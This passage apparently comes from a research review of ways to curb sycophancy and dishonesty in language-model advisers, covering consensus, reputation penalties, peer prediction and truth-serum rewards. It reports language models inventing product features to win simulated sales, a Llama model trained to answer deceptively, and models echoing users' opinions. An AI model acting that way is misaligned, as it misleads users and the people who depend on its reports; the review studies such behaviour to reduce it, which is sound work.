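Developers can seal answers with little effort by giving each agent a separate prompt. This avoids the losses that Hussain and Nielbo measured when models saw a group unanimously give a wrong answer, but it also gives up the corrections that discussion can bring. *one axis no brake* points out that a model may drop a correct answer after seeing its peers' answers just as readily as it corrects a mistake. Equal rates lower the accuracy of a model that is usually right. If a model starts at 70% accuracy, abandons 20% of its right answers and repairs 20% of its wrong ones, its accuracy falls to 62%. It would need to repair about 47% of its wrong answers to break even.

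However, separate prompts do not make errors independent. In *Consensus is Not Verification*, Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) asked five open models yes-or-no questions about facts, common sense, expert knowledge and future events. They collected 25 answers from each model, each generated without access to the others. They tried five ways of combining the 125 answers, and none was consistently more accurate than asking once. On questions about future events, none did better than chance.

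*LLMs as a Jury* (2026) reports better results for reasoning problems. It compares ways of choosing among 12 candidate answers from one strong model. Choosing by agreement across different models did better on all seven benchmarks than choosing the strong model's most frequent answer, by 0.5 to 20 percentage points.

The type of question may explain much of the difference. On a yes-or-no question, everyone who is wrong gives the same wrong answer. A hard mathematics problem has many possible wrong answers, so models that get it wrong can disagree with each other, while those that get it right agree. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues found that the most common wrong answer accounted for 65–87% of errors on one set of mathematics problems, but only 20–63% on problems from AIME, a difficult competition. *LLMs as a Jury* also reports some of its best results on AIME. Using models from different developers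 can also help. *Learning to Trust the Crowd* (2026) found that mixing the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families made agreement more informative.

### Complaints in place of the truth

Sometimes the evaluator never learns the truth and gets only a noisy signal of it. *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) simulates a marketplace in which language models write product listings. The models often invented features to win sales, even when prompted to be honest. The platform could not check the features and saw only complaints, some of which satisfied buyers had filed by mistake.

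The researchers' penalty lowers a merchant's reputation, and with it future sales, by

c × (1 + λr) × max(0, D − τ).

Here D is the complaint rate, r is the merchant's current reputation from 0 to 1, and c sets the overall severity. The threshold τ, about 7.5% in the experiments, keeps honest merchants from being penalised for the complaints they receive. The factor λ, about 3.6, makes the penalty 4.6 times as severe for a merchant with a perfect reputation as for one with none, because buyers scrutinise trusted sellers less. Honest merchants kept all their sales under this rule, compared with 91% under a flat penalty without a threshold.

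The penalty protected buyers partly by reducing dishonest merchants' sales, but by itself it hardly changed what the merchants wrote. They became more honest only when a fall in reputation also triggered a note asking them to reconsider whatever might have caused it. When the note stayed in their memory, the share of invented claims fell by about 60 percentage points in the two open models and by 17 and 34 points in the two commercial ones. A general request to reflect, given at the same moments, had almost no effect.

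Yang and colleagues interpret this as self-interest, because merchants kept inventing features when there was no penalty for it. But those merchants never received the note. A version of the note that appeared in every round made merchants honest even when lying carried no penalty. This suggests that the note's wording matters apart from any loss of sales, whereas an adviser with career concerns would not need a reminder.

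The scheme also depends on misled customers complaining more than satisfied ones. Suppose satisfied buyers complain at rate p, misled buyers at rate d, and the platform sets its threshold at (1 + m)p. A merchant can then mislead a share of buyers equal to

mp ÷ (d − p)

without any penalty. If p is 5%, m is one half and d is 60%, this share is 4.5%. If d is only 10%, the share is 50%. Sycophancy probably resembles the second case, because people in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues rated agreeable answers more highly. Users who never discover the mistake will not complain about it.

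### Scoring answers by other answers

Peer prediction needs neither the truth nor complaints. It scores a report by how well it predicts other people's reports. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, use the score

log Pr(other answer | this answer) − log Pr(other answer),

where a separate model, called the expert, supplies both probabilities.

Suppose two answers are equally likely and two advisers each have an independent signal that is right 70% of the time. If both are honest, their answers match 58% of the time. With natural logarithms, an honest adviser then expects a score of about 0.013, while one who reports the opposite of his signal expects −0.039. Paying for simple agreement would be worse, because it would reward an adviser for giving an answer everyone already expects, which adds nothing to the prediction.

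Qiu and colleagues first trained a Llama model with 8 billion weights to give deceptive answers. They then used peer prediction to rank answers from four copies of Llama, one of which was told to deceive, and trained the deceptive model to prefer the higher-ranked answers. This restored most of its lost accuracy, even though the model that supplied the probabilities for peer prediction had only 135 million weights. Asking a model with 7 billion weights to judge the answers directly worked less well. However, most of the copies had not been told to deceive, whereas sycophancy can push every copy in the same direction.

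Shared errors undermine the method because they also make answers predictable. If both advisers in the example repeat the user's opinion, their answers always match. An expert model that is shown the opinion can predict both answers, so the score is 0, which is less than the score for honesty. If the expert is not shown the opinion but has learned that the answers match, the score rises to 0.69, more than 50 times the score for honesty. A developer can show the expert the user's opinion, but it is much harder to list every misconception that the models learned from similar training text.

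Denisov-Blanch and colleagues found that models can make similar choices even when there is no right answer. When they gave models strings of random characters and made them choose A, B, C or D, the choices of some pairs of models had a correlation of up to 0.35. They also tried choosing whichever answer was more popular than the models had predicted. This method can find the truth when a knowledgeable minority expects the majority to be wrong. On one set of expert-level questions, reversing the method's choice was right 80% of the time, but on the other sets it did no better than chance.

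Mytsyk and colleagues used a related method, the Bayesian Truth Serum, as a training reward against sycophancy. Their model answered each true-or-false question 64 times, each time also predicting what percentage of people would say "true". Answers scored higher if they were more common than predicted, and accurate predictions also raised the score. Suppose a user believes a claim, and 40 of the 64 answers say "true". If the typical prediction was that 75% would say "true", that answer is less common than expected and scores −0.18, while "false" scores 0.41. If the typical prediction was 50%, "true" scores 0.22 and "false" −0.29, so the reward encourages agreement with the user. If all 64 answers and predictions fully agree with the user, every answer scores zero and the model learns nothing.

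In SmolLM3, the method reduced the share of answers that changed with the user's opinion from 23% to 4%, about as much as rewarding correctness did. But with an ordinary prompt, that share changed by no more than 3 percentage points in three of the four other models, and none of these changes was significant. The fourth, Phi-3, improved by 9 points after the researchers used correct answers to choose which version to keep.

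The theory also explains the success poorly. A reward for accurate predictions alone, which ignores whether the answer is true, still reduced the share by 14 points. A variant with stronger theoretical guarantees for small groups did not reduce it significantly. Mytsyk and colleagues suspect that most of the reduction comes from giving rarer answers larger rewards. Even in theory, the method rewards a model for reporting its own belief, so it cannot correct a mistake that all 64 answers share.

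### The remedies compared

| Remedy | Assumption it needs | Does AI meet it? | Evidence on AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewarding correct answers | Somebody knows the truth | On checkable questions | Large reduction in sycophancy in one small model |
| Feedback after the outcome | The outcome comes out whatever the advice was | Sometimes, or with a good simulation | Good for false sales claims, weak for sycophancy |
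| Checking whether a question was answerable | Somebody can tell | Where training includes known examples | Theory only |
| Weaker optimisation and fixed rules | The lost improvements matter less than the sycophancy | Unclear, and depends on the use | Indirect |
| Concealing actions | The evaluator can afford not to look | In scoring, but not in safety monitoring | Theory only |
| Sealed answers | Advisers make different mistakes | Only partly, even with separate prompts | Mixed: helps on some reasoning problems, no consistent gain on yes-or-no questions |
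| Juniors speak first | Advisers copy those who spoke earlier | Often, but sealing is as cheap | Theory only |
| Reputation penalty | Misled customers complain, and the adviser responds to the loss | Doubtful for agreeable advice; models needed a reminder | Good for invented product features, untested for sycophancy |
| Peer prediction | The scorer knows about any shared influence on the answers | For the user's opinion, but not for shared misconceptions | Large effect in one small model, little in three others |
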